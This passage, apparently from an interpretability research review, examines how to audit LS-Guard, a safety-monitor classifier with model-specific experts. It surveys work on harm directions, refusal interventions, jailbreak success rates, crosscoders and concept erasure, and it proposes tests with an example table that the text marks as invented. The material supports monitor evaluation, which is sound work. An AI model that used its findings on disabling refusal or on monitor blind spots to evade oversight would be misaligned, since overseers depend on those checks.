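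Representational independence would be a better goal for LS-Guard's experts than orthogonal weights, but it would not guarantee that they separate shared from model-specific features. Suppose a network records a prompt's harmfulness on two axes, giving the vector (3, 3, 40), where the third number stands for everything else. Setting the first number to zero changes the cosine with the second axis only from 0.0746 to 0.0748. If later layers do not mix the axes, the two directions are practically independent even though they hold the same information.

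### What can be decoded and what the model uses

Some models contain information about harm that they do not act on. Aziz and colleagues found that the three models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in widely used languages but only 43.9% in the six languages with the least training data. The harm direction still distinguished harmful from harmless prompts in these six languages. The models often failed to act on this information because the harmful prompts tended to have lower harm scores than those in widely used languages, and so less often reached the level at which the models refuse.

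Aziz and colleagues tested this explanation by strengthening the harm direction, which restored many of the missing refusals. They then used a small classifier, adjusted with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per language, to strengthen the direction only for prompts judged harmful and weaken it for the others. The gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts widened from about 34 to 54.5 percentage points. So the direction influences refusal, even in languages where the model had underused it. The model still didn't refuse some prompts, which suggests that harm scores are only part of the explanation.

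Llorente-Saguer's models show the same gap between what a model represents and how it behaves, but more clearly. Probes detected harmful intent about as well in the versions with refusal disabled as in the originals, with AUROC within 0.003, so no one could tell from a probe alone which model would refuse a dangerous request and which would answer it.

An intervention that has no effect is harder to interpret. When Shah and colleagues removed all 55 harm directions from Llama, the share of safe responses to harmful prompts barely changed, from 89% to 91%. However, new probes they trained after removing each original direction were again highly accurate. The model may therefore normally use the original directions but have relied on the remaining harm information once they were removed. Strengthening the main direction did change behaviour, cutting the success rate of one type of jailbreak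 from 94% to 50%. Fomin found the same redundancy in a classifier. Removing all 14 shortcut features changed AUROC by only 0.1 points, so he does not claim that they cause the poor results on unseen collections.

An intervention that has an effect still needs a control. Mohammad and Bayazıt changed their harm direction in a middle layer of Llama, and the refusal rate on 200 jailbreak prompts fell from 94.5% to 61.0%. The same change in an early or late layer left the rate at 88% or 89%, so the size of the effect depends on the layer. They did not test a random direction in the middle layer, which would have shown how much of the drop was specific to the harm direction and how much came from disturbing the layer.

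A linear probe may predict a behavior as well as a nonlinear one but be less useful for changing it. Kirch and colleagues found that the two kinds of probe predicted the success of familiar attacks about equally well, but interventions based on the nonlinear probe had much larger effects. Without intervention, the models complied with 21.0% of harmful requests on average. Interventions based on the nonlinear probe could lower this to 4.8% or raise it to 41.0%, while those based on the linear probe could lower it to 15.2% or raise it to 27.8%.

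A probe on LS-Guard's experts could therefore find leakage in the central expert without showing that the classifier uses the leaked information to detect harmful replies.

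## Comparisons of features between models

A harm feature found inside one model may not exist in another. Researchers compare models feature by feature using crosscoders, which Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2024. A crosscoder learns one dictionary of features for two models, and researchers then label each feature as shared or exclusive to one model. Crosscoders are the closest tested parallel to what LS-Guard attempts, and researchers have checked their labels much more thoroughly.

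### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder extends the sparse autoencoder to two models. Both models process the same text, and the crosscoder reads an internal vector from each. From the two vectors it computes a single list of feature activations, most of them zero. It then approximates each model's vector using that model's own directions:

h_base ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ,base

h_chat ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ,chat.

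Here fⱼ is the activation of feature j, which is the same for both models, and dⱼ,base and dⱼ,chat are its directions in the two models. If one of these directions has length zero, the feature contributes nothing to that model's approximation. The decoder-norm measure compares the two lengths:

Δ = ½ × (1 + (|d_chat| − |d_base|) / max(|d_chat|, |d_base|)).

Δ is 0.5 when the lengths are equal, 1 when the feature has no direction in the base model, and 0 when it has none in the chat model. To compare more than two models, *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses each model's share of the total length instead.

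### Exclusive features created by the training loss

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared the base version of Gemma 2 2B with Google's chat-tuned version. Of the 73,728 features in a standard crosscoder, 3,176 counted as "chat-only" because their Δ was at least 0.9. Minder and colleagues found that most of these also existed in the base model, although earlier researchers had suggested that such features were concepts introduced by chat training.

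The cause was the L1 penalty, the part of the training loss that keeps activations sparse. The penalty for each feature is its activation times the sum of its two lengths, fⱼ(|dⱼ,base| + |dⱼ,chat|). This can produce false chat-only features in two ways.

In complete shrinkage, the penalty removes a direction that the base model uses. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, its activation is 1, and the loss is the squared error plus 0.6 per unit of direction length. Keeping the base direction at its full length adds 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 to the loss, while dropping it adds only 0.3² = 0.09. No length in between gives a lower loss, so training shrinks the base direction to zero. The chat direction remains because dropping it would add 1 to the loss, while keeping it at full length adds only 0.6. Δ is then 1, although the concept is in both models.

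In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits a shared concept into two features. Suppose both models represent a concept with strength 1. A single shared feature has a penalty of 1 × (1 + 1) = 2. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature that are active on the same texts reconstruct both models just as well, and their penalties also total 1 + 1 = 2, so the loss is the same in both cases. Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only features whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of these pairs, the features were mostly active in different contexts, so the models may represent some concepts in the same way but use them on different texts.

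### Latent scaling

To find the false features, Minder and colleagues developed a test called latent scaling. It takes a feature's activations and its chat direction, and finds the multiple β that best fits the base model's vectors:

β_base = the β that minimizes Σ |β f d_chat − h_base|², summed over texts.

The same calculation with the chat model's vectors gives β_chat. The ratio β_base / β_chat is near 0 if the feature is specific to the chat model and near 1 if it is equally present in both.

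Two further ratios identify the cause. The error ratio replaces the models' vectors with what the crosscoder's other features fail to reconstruct, which still contains a shrunken concept. In the shrinkage example, it is 0.3 / 1 = 0.3. The reconstruction ratio uses the crosscoder's reconstructions instead, which contain a decoupled concept because a different feature supplies it. In the decoupling example, it is 1. Minder and colleagues call a feature chat-specific only if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5, so neither example qualifies.

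They also trained crosscoders with BatchTopK, which replaces the L1 penalty with a limit on the number of activations. It keeps the strongest activations in each batch of texts and sets the rest to zero. Since the loss no longer penalizes length directly, training is less likely to shrink a useful direction. Splitting a shared concept into two features uses two of the limited activations instead of one, which discourages decoupling.

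The table shows how many features each method labelled exclusive to the model with more training. A label counts as false if the feature's scaling ratio was above 0.6.

| Models compared | L1: exclusive | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
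| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and a medical version | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, before and after more training | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

For Gemma, 133 of the 134 BatchTopK features passed the test, but the number of features that count as belonging to the chat model alone depends on the cut-off for both methods. Of the 3,176 features from the L1 crosscoder, 982 had both ratios below 0.6 but only 13 had both below 0.2. Of the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest Δ, 2,035 had both ratios below 0.6 and 301 had both below 0.2. BatchTopK is better at either cut-off.

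BatchTopK also has a bias in the opposite direction, toward shared features. Minder and colleagues explain that it selects a shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, for a total of 1.2, over an exclusive feature that reduces the error by 1 in a single model. BatchTopK may therefore have missed some exclusive features where the table shows zeros. When Minder and colleagues chose the strongest activations separately for each model, they found more chat-only features, but also more decoupling.

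Other changes to the method can hide exclusive features too. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) tested a crosscoder that groups directions into blocks, using artificial data with 64 shared features and 32 exclusive to each model. The crosscoder often put a feature exclusive to one model in the same block as a feature exclusive to the other. Such a block has directions in both models, so comparing their lengths would make the block look shared.

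Minder and colleagues also checked the labels with an intervention. They added sets of chat features to the base model's internal vectors, fed the result into the later layers of the chat model, and measured how far its predictions were from the chat model's normal ones. With BatchTopK, adding the half of the features with the highest Δ closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens of the reply, while adding the other half closed 6%. With the L1 crosscoder, the features with the highest Δ did no better than the rest, but ranking by latent scaling did identify the important ones.

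Even features that are genuinely exclusive to one model may represent something mundane. About 40% of the chat-only features from BatchTopK were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's replies. Others were more relevant to safety, including one for requests for harmful instructions and one for stereotypes. When Minder and colleagues strengthened the harmful-instructions feature, the model began its answer to a question about making cheese with a refusal.

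### Reserving features for one model

Some researchers build the division into the dictionary, as LS-Guard does with its experts. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserve one part of the dictionary for each model and a third part for both. Features in one model's part have a direction of length zero in the other model by construction, so their Δ is always exactly 0 or 1. Δ is therefore not evidence that these features are model-specific, and they need a different test.

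The developer also sets the number of exclusive features in advance. If a crosscoder reserves 5% of its dictionary for a model that has fewer distinctive features than that, training can fill the remaining slots with shared concepts or noise. Some designs guard against this by forcing part of the dictionary to be shared. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) forces 6% of its features to be shared, to discourage the crosscoder from explaining common structure with exclusive features alone.

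In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained a small mixture-of-experts model and a dense model on the same text. Using a crosscoder that forces some features to be shared, they found 910 features exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model, 3,226 exclusive to the dense model and 18,940 shared. They conclude that the mixture-of-experts model learns fewer but more specialized features.

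These counts are weak evidence for that conclusion. The counts depend on the ratio between the penalties for shared and exclusive features, which Chaudhari and colleagues had to raise from the recommended 0.1–0.2 to about 0.7 to distinguish the groups. They also used looser cut-offs than Minder and colleagues, counting any feature with Δ below 0.3 or above 0.7 as exclusive. They did not use interventions or read example texts to check whether the exclusive features were real, though they recommend such a qualitative analysis as future work.

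Chaudhari and colleagues compared the directions of features labelled shared and found that many had a cosine similarity near zero between the two models. A few pointed in opposite directions. They take the low similarities as a sign that the standard crosscoder overestimates what the models share. But they trained the models separately from scratch, so nothing makes the coordinates of one correspond to those of the other. A feature with the same role in both could point in almost any direction in each, so a low cosine similarity is not evidence against sharing.

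### Testing whether a reserved feature is exclusive

Artificial data let researchers check every label. Jiralerspong and Bricken created two artificial models with 2,048 concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one model. Their design recovered more of these 102 than a standard crosscoder did, especially with small dictionaries. It usually also produced more false positives, including shared concepts that it labelled exclusive. They consider this a good trade-off for a safety audit, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than investigating a harmless one.

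For real models, they tested whether a feature has a counterpart in the other model. They trained a linear map, without using the crosscoder, to translate Llama-3.1-8B's internal vectors into Qwen3-8B's. They then strengthened a feature in its own model and the translated direction in the other, and a language model rated the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating, so a feature whose effect did not transfer at all scores 5. Features from the reserved parts scored 5 more often than the most exclusive features from a standard crosscoder.

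This test is useful because it does not rely on the crosscoder's own labels. However, a high score can also come from a poor translation, because the map minimizes average error and may lose a rare concept that both models have. Jiralerspong and Bricken also scored only interpretable features with clear effects, so the results do not describe the reserved parts as a whole. They report that most features labelled exclusive did not capture meaningful differences in behaviour.

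The best examples are convincing. One Qwen feature controlled how closely answers followed the positions of the Chinese Communist Party, and one Llama feature controlled claims of American superiority. Each had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other. Across five training runs with different seeds or reserved shares, the broad Chinese Communist Party feature appeared in all five and the American superiority feature in four. Narrower features, such as one about Taiwan, appeared in only two or three.

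Jiralerspong and Bricken are careful to say that an exclusive feature concerns how a model represents something, which does not mean the other model lacks the concept. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, provide a good illustration. They studied ten models that other researchers had deliberately given a known quirk by fine-tuning, such as a false belief about baking. Their crosscoder reserves 80% of its features for differences and adds a loss that makes these features predict the difference between the two models' vectors:

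L_Δ = |(h_tuned − h_base) − (D_tuned − D_base) z_Δ|².

D_tuned and D_base contain the two models' directions, and z_Δ contains only the activations of the reserved features, so shared features cannot explain the difference.

Kassem and colleagues took the three most exclusive features from each comparison, strengthened or weakened them, and read the texts that activated them most. They found a feature related to the quirk added by fine-tuning in all ten models, while an earlier design with features forced to be shared succeeded in six. Because the researchers already knew the quirk, this is better evidence than a plausible name for a feature of unknown origin.

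However, many of these features also worked in the base model. The base model normally rejected the claim that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but accepted it when Kassem and colleagues strengthened the feature supposedly specific to the tuned model. For harmful advice, they interpret this as a capability the base model had but did not normally use. Adding the direction may instead have supplied the missing information, since the later layers of the two models are nearly the same. Either way, these features would fail a test that requires a feature to have no effect in the other model.

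Kassem and colleagues also ran their method on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. On a scale where 0.5 means equal lengths, every reserved feature fell between 0.492 and 0.506, and none passed the other checks. This control is important because a method designed to find differences might report differences that don't exist. However, it is an easy test because identical copies produce identical vectors. Two models fine-tuned on the same data with different random seeds would be a harder test.

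### Leakage into the shared part

A reserved feature can be real while the shared part holds much of the same information. In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) looked for this overlap by comparing the base version of Qwen2.5-3B with a version that other researchers had trained to call software tools. They used 48 crosscoders with different settings, 36 of which had reserved parts.

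They replaced each model's internal vectors with the crosscoder's reconstruction and tested the models on 100 prompts. The base model had never chosen a correct tool on these prompts, but with the reconstructed vectors it chose one 6.8% of the time on average. The features reserved for the trained model cannot affect the base model's reconstructed vectors, so in the crosscoders with reserved features, this ability must have come through the rest of the dictionary. The increase was 6.1 points for those crosscoders and 8.9 points for the others. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.12), so reserving features did not clearly reduce leakage.

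The base model named the right tool in ordinary prose but never produced the required format. Shportko and colleagues suggest that the shared part held some of the knowledge of which tool to choose, while the exact format remained in the exclusive part. The exclusive features they examined mostly detected tool-call templates.

With 5% of the dictionary reserved for each model, penalizing the exclusive features reduced the trained model's average gain from reconstruction from 34.8 to 25.8 points. Shportko and colleagues infer that the penalty pushed information about tools into the shared part, and they conclude that the exclusive part concentrates the difference between the models but doesn't contain all of it. The inference is plausible, but each average covers only six crosscoders, and the gains of individual crosscoders ranged from 7 to 64 points.

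The strengthening experiments show why a feature's effect on behaviour does not establish that it is exclusive to one model. Strengthening a single exclusive feature raised the share of correct tool calls by 65 percentage points, while strengthening 38 shared features raised it by 62.5. The exclusive feature was a more convenient way to control the behaviour, but the shared features could produce nearly the same result. Both figures are the best of many settings tried on the same 40 prompts, so they are probably somewhat too high.

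### How much weakness models have in common

The more a subject model's weaknesses differ from those of other models, the more its specific expert could usefully learn. The evidence suggests that models share a large part of their weaknesses. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks and found that three factors explained most of the variance between models: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), a smaller audit that included low-resource languages, found that 41.7% of the test prompts got past every model. Some of that overlap is due to chance, because attacks succeeded 64.8% of the time overall.

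Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, offers a way to separate common from model-specific failures. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) gives each model one safety level θ, and each prompt a difficulty b and a number a for how sharply it distinguishes safer from less safe models. The probability of a safe reply is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

With a = 1, θ = 2 and b = 1, the model should reply safely about 73% of the time. If it does so only 30% of the time, the gap may reflect a model-specific weakness. A model that is less safe than others on every prompt has a low θ and no such gap.

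Models that share a few common factors can still differ in ways that matter. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) examined unsafe replies to requests that could serve either a harmless or a harmful purpose. Some models mostly failed to recognize that the request called for a limited answer, while others often recognized this but included unsafe details anyway. Models with similar safety rates could differ in this way, so the overall rate does not show why a model fails.

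Models that share a representation do not necessarily share a weakness either. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026) cites Usama and Chang's finding that information shared between models can have little causal influence on their predictions, even though it can be read from each model.

### From activations to text

The results of Minder and colleagues support only a limited conclusion about LS-Guard, that a training objective can create features that falsely look specific to one model and that a test after training can detect them. The rates of falsely model-specific features in crosscoders do not apply to LS-Guard, which uses a different penalty. But its penalty has a weakness similar to the one that causes latent decoupling, because two experts can encode the same sign of harm along orthogonal directions without increasing the penalty.

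The parallel between crosscoders and safety classifiers fails because they take different inputs. A crosscoder receives the internal vectors of both models, so researchers can check directly whether a feature that seems exclusive to one model is also present in the other. A safety classifier such as LS-Guard receives only text. Its experts are parts of one classifier, and their features describe patterns in requests and replies. A feature could help recognize unsafe replies from Qwen without corresponding to anything inside Qwen, and it could be useless for Llama's replies even if both models had the same internal weakness.

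The two systems also have different training objectives. A crosscoder is trained to reconstruct as much as possible of both models' vectors, which encourages it to represent any large difference between them. LS-Guard is trained only to predict a safety label. If a subject model has an unusual weakness but its unsafe replies look like those of other models, the central expert can flag them, and training doesn't encourage the specific expert to represent that weakness.

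## How to test and describe the features of such a monitor

LS-Guard reads only text, so an auditor cannot compare its experts with a subject model's internal vectors, as latent scaling does for crosscoders. The auditor can still experiment on the classifier itself. Seven tests help to choose between four explanations of what the experts have learned:

- **True separation.** The central expert holds general signs of harm. Each specific expert holds information about the requests its subject model tends to answer.
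- **Redundant copies.** All experts hold the same signs of harm and write them along orthogonal directions.
- **Arbitrary mixture.** General and model-specific information are blended across the experts, and another training run could have blended them differently.
- **Style or base rate.** The specific expert recognizes how its subject model phrases things, or how often it gives unsafe replies.

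More than one explanation can be partly true of the same classifier.

The tests need data that Liang and Liao did not publish for their subject models. The auditor sends each harmful request several times to every subject model and records how often each one gives an unsafe reply. For a subject model M, the excess failure rate on a request is M's rate minus the average rate of the other models. If M gives an unsafe reply 6 times out of 8 and the others average 1 out of 8, the excess is 0.75 − 0.125 = 0.625. Requests with a high excess are M's weak requests. To label general harm independently of M, the auditor uses the other models' replies, each marked safe or unsafe.

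### Probing with control tasks

The auditor trains one set of probes to recognize unsafe replies from the other models, and another to recognize M's weak requests. Both sets read the central expert and M's expert. For the weak requests, the auditor gives the classifier the request without a reply, which Liang and Liao's definition of the input allows. The probe then cannot use M's phrasing. It also cannot use M's overall failure rate, because that rate is the same for every request.

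A high probe score may reflect what the probe learned rather than what the expert encodes. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this risk in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained probes to predict these labels, which a probe can only learn by memorizing them. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points.

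Two parts of a model can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Hewitt and Liang found slightly higher accuracy in the first layer of a language model than in the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). An auditor who compares the central expert with a specific one could see the same reversal.

Random labels alone do not rule out topic as an explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether an internal state, copied from one point in a chain of reasoning, will help a model answer correctly. Success depends partly on the state's position in the chain, and the paper uses two controls. One gives all states at a position the same random label. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so a probe can learn only how often each position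 succeeds. For LS-Guard, the auditor would similarly shuffle the weak-request labels within each topic. A probe on M's expert must beat this control to show that it detects more than the topic.

Low selectivity on a control task does not always mean that the probe learned the task itself, because the representation can also make random labels easier to learn. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports 74.48% accuracy on random labels for a probe that had appeared highly selective in the paper's other tests.

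If the monitor is an adapter, the auditor should also train the same probes on an adapter with random weights and the same rank, because some of the harm information comes from the frozen Llama network. Only the difference between the two adapters' probe scores is evidence about what the expert learned in training.

### Swapping experts and shuffling labels

To test whether M's expert is specific to M, the auditor replaces it with another model's expert and runs M's replies through the classifier. With six subject models, testing every pairing of replies and expert gives a six-by-six grid of scores. If the experts are copies of one another, the off-diagonal scores will match those on the diagonal, where each model's replies are scored with its own expert.

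A drop after swapping shows that M's expert fits M's replies better, but the better fit could come from style. To control for this, the auditor has one language model reword all replies in the same voice, keeps only those whose safety label has not changed, and repeats the swap. If the advantage disappears, it came from phrasing. Setting a new threshold for each combination, or comparing AUPRC, removes the effect of base rates. If the features are truly separated, M's expert should keep its advantage after both controls, mainly on requests where M is weak.

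The next test addresses the t-SNE plot of the experts' weights. For every request, the auditor randomly shuffles which subject model's reply goes to which specific expert, then retrains the whole classifier. Each expert now learns from a random mixture of all six models' replies, so it has nothing model-specific to learn. The penalty still pushes the weights apart, so separate clusters will probably appear. If they do, the original plot is not evidence of model-specific knowledge.

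The detection scores from this run are more useful than its plot. If they match the original scores, the specific experts were helping only by adding capacity. If they fall, the experts had used some difference between subject models, though that difference could still be one of style. More generally, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, recommend running a method on scrambled labels or a random model and verifying that the result gets worse.

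### Comparing at equal size and across seeds

To test the orthogonality penalty, the auditor trains the classifier with it, without it, and with an ordinary penalty on weight size instead, tuned just as much. This comparison is easy to make fair because removing the orthogonality penalty doesn't change the number of weights. The auditor then compares the detection scores and the leakage of general harm into M's expert. If leakage is equally low without the penalty, the separation came from the data.

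A version of LS-Guard without specific experts could use a single rank-32 adapter, which would match the capacity LS-Guard uses on each input but not the total capacity of its seven adapters. The run with shuffled labels matches both, so it is the better baseline.

All of these comparisons need several random seeds. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data and the same network can learn very different features when only the seed changes. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that seeds shared only 30% of features in a dictionary of 131,000 for Llama 3 8B. Small dictionaries are more stable. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 91.8% of the features in a dictionary of 512 had a match under another seed, compared with 54.5% in a dictionary of 32,768.

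A feature that fails to reappear when an autoencoder is retrained may still lie in a subspace that does reappear. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same activations from GPT-2 and counted two features as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. About half of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about a tenth in at most 5%. The unstable features lay in much the same subspace in each run. They also created artificial data with 20 true features in a two-dimensional plane, and the autoencoders recovered the plane but represented it with different directions in each run.

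The penalty does not favor any particular direction inside a specific expert, so the auditor should compare whole output subspaces, rather than individual directions, across runs with different seeds and starting values. Two random 16-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space have an average overlap of 16/4,096, or about 0.004, so even an overlap of 0.1 would be far above chance.

The auditor can also test whether the experts have stable roles across two runs. For each specific expert, the auditor lists how much it raises or lowers the classifier's score on each reply in a fixed set, then matches experts between the runs by the correlation between their lists. If the roles are stable, Mistral's expert in one run should match Mistral's in the other. Random matching would get one of the six pairs right on average, and all six with probability 1 in 720.

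Testing whether a feature reappears under different seeds can refute its description but cannot confirm it. An expert that recognizes Gemma's apologies will probably do so under every seed, even if its description is wrong. A plausible description cannot replace the test either. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, and automatic explanations of the resulting features could still score highly even though they mostly failed to reappear.

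### Erasing harm from one expert

To find out whether the classifier uses the harm information that a probe finds in an expert, the auditor can erase that information from the expert's output and measure how much detection worsens.

*LEACE* (2023) provides a way to do this with a small change to the vectors. It rests on a theorem that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average vector. For a label with two values, such as safe and unsafe, the method can be written as

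r(x) = x − g (ẑ(x) − z̄) / v.

Here x is the expert's output, ẑ(x) is the best linear prediction of the label from x, z̄ is the label's average, and v is the variance of the predictions. The vector g contains the covariance of each coordinate of x with the label, and all of these covariances are zero after this change.

The paper's experiments include a control that erases a random subspace of the same size. Erasing information about parts of speech from every layer of LLaMA 7B raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while random erasure left it at 0.69.

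For LS-Guard, the auditor would erase information about general harm from M's expert, then from the central expert, and then from both. Erasing it from both is essential for detecting copies, because if either expert can supply the information, removing it from only one will have little effect on the monitor's performance.

The guarantee covers only linear classifiers, which is a serious limitation because harm and failure are linked. Suppose an expert outputs both H (harmful request) and F (failure) from the earlier example. LEACE replaces H with a constant and F with F − 0.2H plus a constant. A nonlinear classifier can still recover H from this new value of F. LEACE also changes F, which the specific expert is supposed to represent.

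He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this conflict is general. When two labels are associated, a representation that carries linear information about the first must also carry linear information about the second, either overall or among examples with the same value of the first. In one test, they erased information about the presence of a chest tube, a common treatment for a collapsed lung, from representations of chest X-rays. A linear probe for the tube then scored exactly 0.5 AUROC on the data used for the erasure, as the method guarantees. But among X-rays with the same diagnosis, a classifier could still detect the tube with an AUROC of 0.771. The erasure also reduced a linear probe's AUROC for collapsed lung from 0.907 to 0.731.

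The alternative, TC-LEACE, erases the second label separately within each value of the first. It kept the AUROC for the diagnosis at 0.865 and left about the same amount of information about tubes (0.767). In the example with H and F, TC-LEACE would leave F unchanged and keep only as much information about H as F reveals. An auditor should therefore erase general harm separately within M's weak requests and within all other requests, then test each group for remaining harm information, using nonlinear probes on new data.

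### Holding out a subject model

If the central expert has learned to recognize harm in general, it should work on replies from a subject model that was not in its training data. To test this, the auditor trains LS-Guard on replies from five subject models and scores the central expert alone on replies from the sixth. The auditor then compares that score with the score of a central expert trained on the same total number of replies from all six models. Fomin's test applies the same logic to prompt collections. His retention measure would show which of the central expert's features depended on the missing model.

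Liang and Liao mention held-out subject models when they explain the stability term, but their tables cover only models that LS-Guard was trained on. An operator with several versions of one model should hold them all out together. Chang and colleagues found nearly identical weak points in models built on the same base, so leaving one version in the training data would make the test too easy.

The auditor then trains a new specific expert for the sixth model while keeping the central expert fixed. The auditor should check any gain with the same two controls used in the swap test, which are another model's expert and reworded replies.

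### What each explanation predicts

The table gives the expected result of each test, assuming the controls work. He et al. fixed their hypotheses and criteria before their main experiment, and an auditor should do the same, because most of these results are easy to explain away afterwards.

| Test | True separation | Redundant copies | Arbitrary mixture | Style or base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
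| Probe for general harm | Central expert only | Both experts | Both experts | Mainly central expert |
| Probe for M's weak requests | M's expert only | Neither | Both experts | Neither |
| Swap in another model's expert | Worse on M's weak requests, even after rewording | No change | Worse on many kinds of request | Worse, until rewording or a new threshold |
| Shuffle subject-model labels | Clusters remain, scores fall | Clusters remain, scores hold | Clusters remain, scores fall | Clusters remain, scores fall |
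| Turn the penalty on | Less harm information in M's expert | Same information, new directions | No consistent change | Little change |
| Change the seed | Same roles | Same roles | Roles vary | Same roles |
| Erase general harm | Large loss from central expert only | Large loss only when erased from both | Loss from either expert | Large loss from central expert only |
| Hold out M, then add an expert | Central expert works; new one helps on weak requests | Central expert works; new one adds little | Central expert works less well | Central expert works; new one helps until rewording or a new threshold |

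No single row is enough to establish true separation, but the second and third come closest because they distinguish a model's weak points from its style. A smaller audit could start with those two and skip the retraining.

### An invented example

All numbers in this example are invented. An auditor tests the specific expert for a model M and gets the following results, averaged over five seeds. Differences below 0.003 are within the noise.

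| Measurement | Result | Control |
|---|---|---|
| General harm in central expert (AUROC) | 0.91 | 0.70, random adapter |
| General harm in M's expert (AUROC) | 0.88 | 0.70, random adapter |
| M's weak requests in M's expert (AUROC) | 0.64 | 0.62, labels shuffled within topic |
| Detection with M's expert (AUPRC) | 0.940 | 0.922, no specific expert |
| Detection with another model's expert | 0.924 | 0.922, no specific expert |
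| Detection with M's expert, replies reworded | 0.925 | 0.922, no specific expert |
| Harm erased from M's expert | 0.936 | 0.940, random direction erased |
| Harm erased from central expert | 0.930 | 0.940, random direction erased |
| Harm erased from both | 0.800 | 0.940, random directions erased |

M's expert raises AUPRC by 0.018, compared with only 0.002 for another model's expert, so the improvement in detection is specific to M.

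The other results suggest a different conclusion. Rewording the replies shrinks the gain from M's expert from 0.018 to 0.003, so about five sixths of the gain depended on phrasing. The probe for M's weak requests beats its control by only 0.02. General harm is almost as easy to read from M's expert as from the central one. Erasing general harm from one expert lowers performance by 0.004 or 0.010, depending on the expert, but erasing it from both lowers performance by 0.140, ten times the two separate losses combined.

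The best description is a mixture of two explanations, redundant copies of general harm and a detector for M's style.

### What an operator can infer

If the classifier flags a reply from M, and the alarm disappears when the operator switches off M's expert, then the alarm depended on the adapter trained on M's replies, for this reply and at the chosen mixing weight. Switching the expert off may put the classifier in a state it never trained in, so the operator should also try another model's expert. The alarm does not show that M has a particular weakness for this kind of request. The operator can check for one directly by sending the request and a few variants to M and the other subject models, several times each. If M answers most of them and the others refuse, M has a weakness there, regardless of what its expert has learned.

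If adding an expert for a new subject model improves detection, that shows only that training on the new model's replies helped. Neither the improvement nor a lack of overlap with the older experts shows that the new model has risks of its own. A seventh specific expert raises the number of pairs in the orthogonality penalty from 21 to 28. If the older experts stay fixed, the seven new pairs push the new expert away from every direction already in use. A weakness that the new model shares with Qwen would therefore tend to end up in a new direction, where it could look like a new kind of weakness.

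Retraining only M's expert has the advantage that it cannot change any decision about the other subject models, but it may not be enough for M. To check, the operator should score the central expert alone on replies from the old and new versions of M, with the same share of unsafe replies in each set. If the central expert does clearly worse on the new version, it may have learned something specific to the old one, which retraining M's expert would not remove.

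M's old and new experts would differ even if M had not changed, because retraining on the same replies with a new seed alters the expert. The operator needs to measure the effect of the seed first, and can attribute only the difference beyond it to the new version of M.

### Matching the wording to the evidence

Names such as "vulnerability expert" imply more than a detection score can support. This is a common problem in interpretability. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) examined 186 claims from 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. That share is approximate because language models rated the claims and agreed only moderately on how strong each one was. Joshi and colleagues also stress that the underlying findings may be correct.

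Claims about a monitor's features fall into three levels, each needing different evidence. A probe supports phrases such as "is decodable from", and an intervention supports phrases such as "ablating X degrades Y". "Encodes" and "represents" imply that the researcher has found the network's own variable for a concept, which neither a probe nor an intervention establishes alone. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) similarly warns against naming a component after a meaningful role just because it is decodable and affects behavior, even if researchers can reverse the effect of removing it.

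For a classifier like LS-Guard, the wording could become stronger in these steps:

| Evidence | Suitable wording |
|---|---|
| The training setup | "the adapter trained on model M's replies" |
| Detection falls without the adapter, across seeds and at equal size | "an adapter that improves detection for M" |
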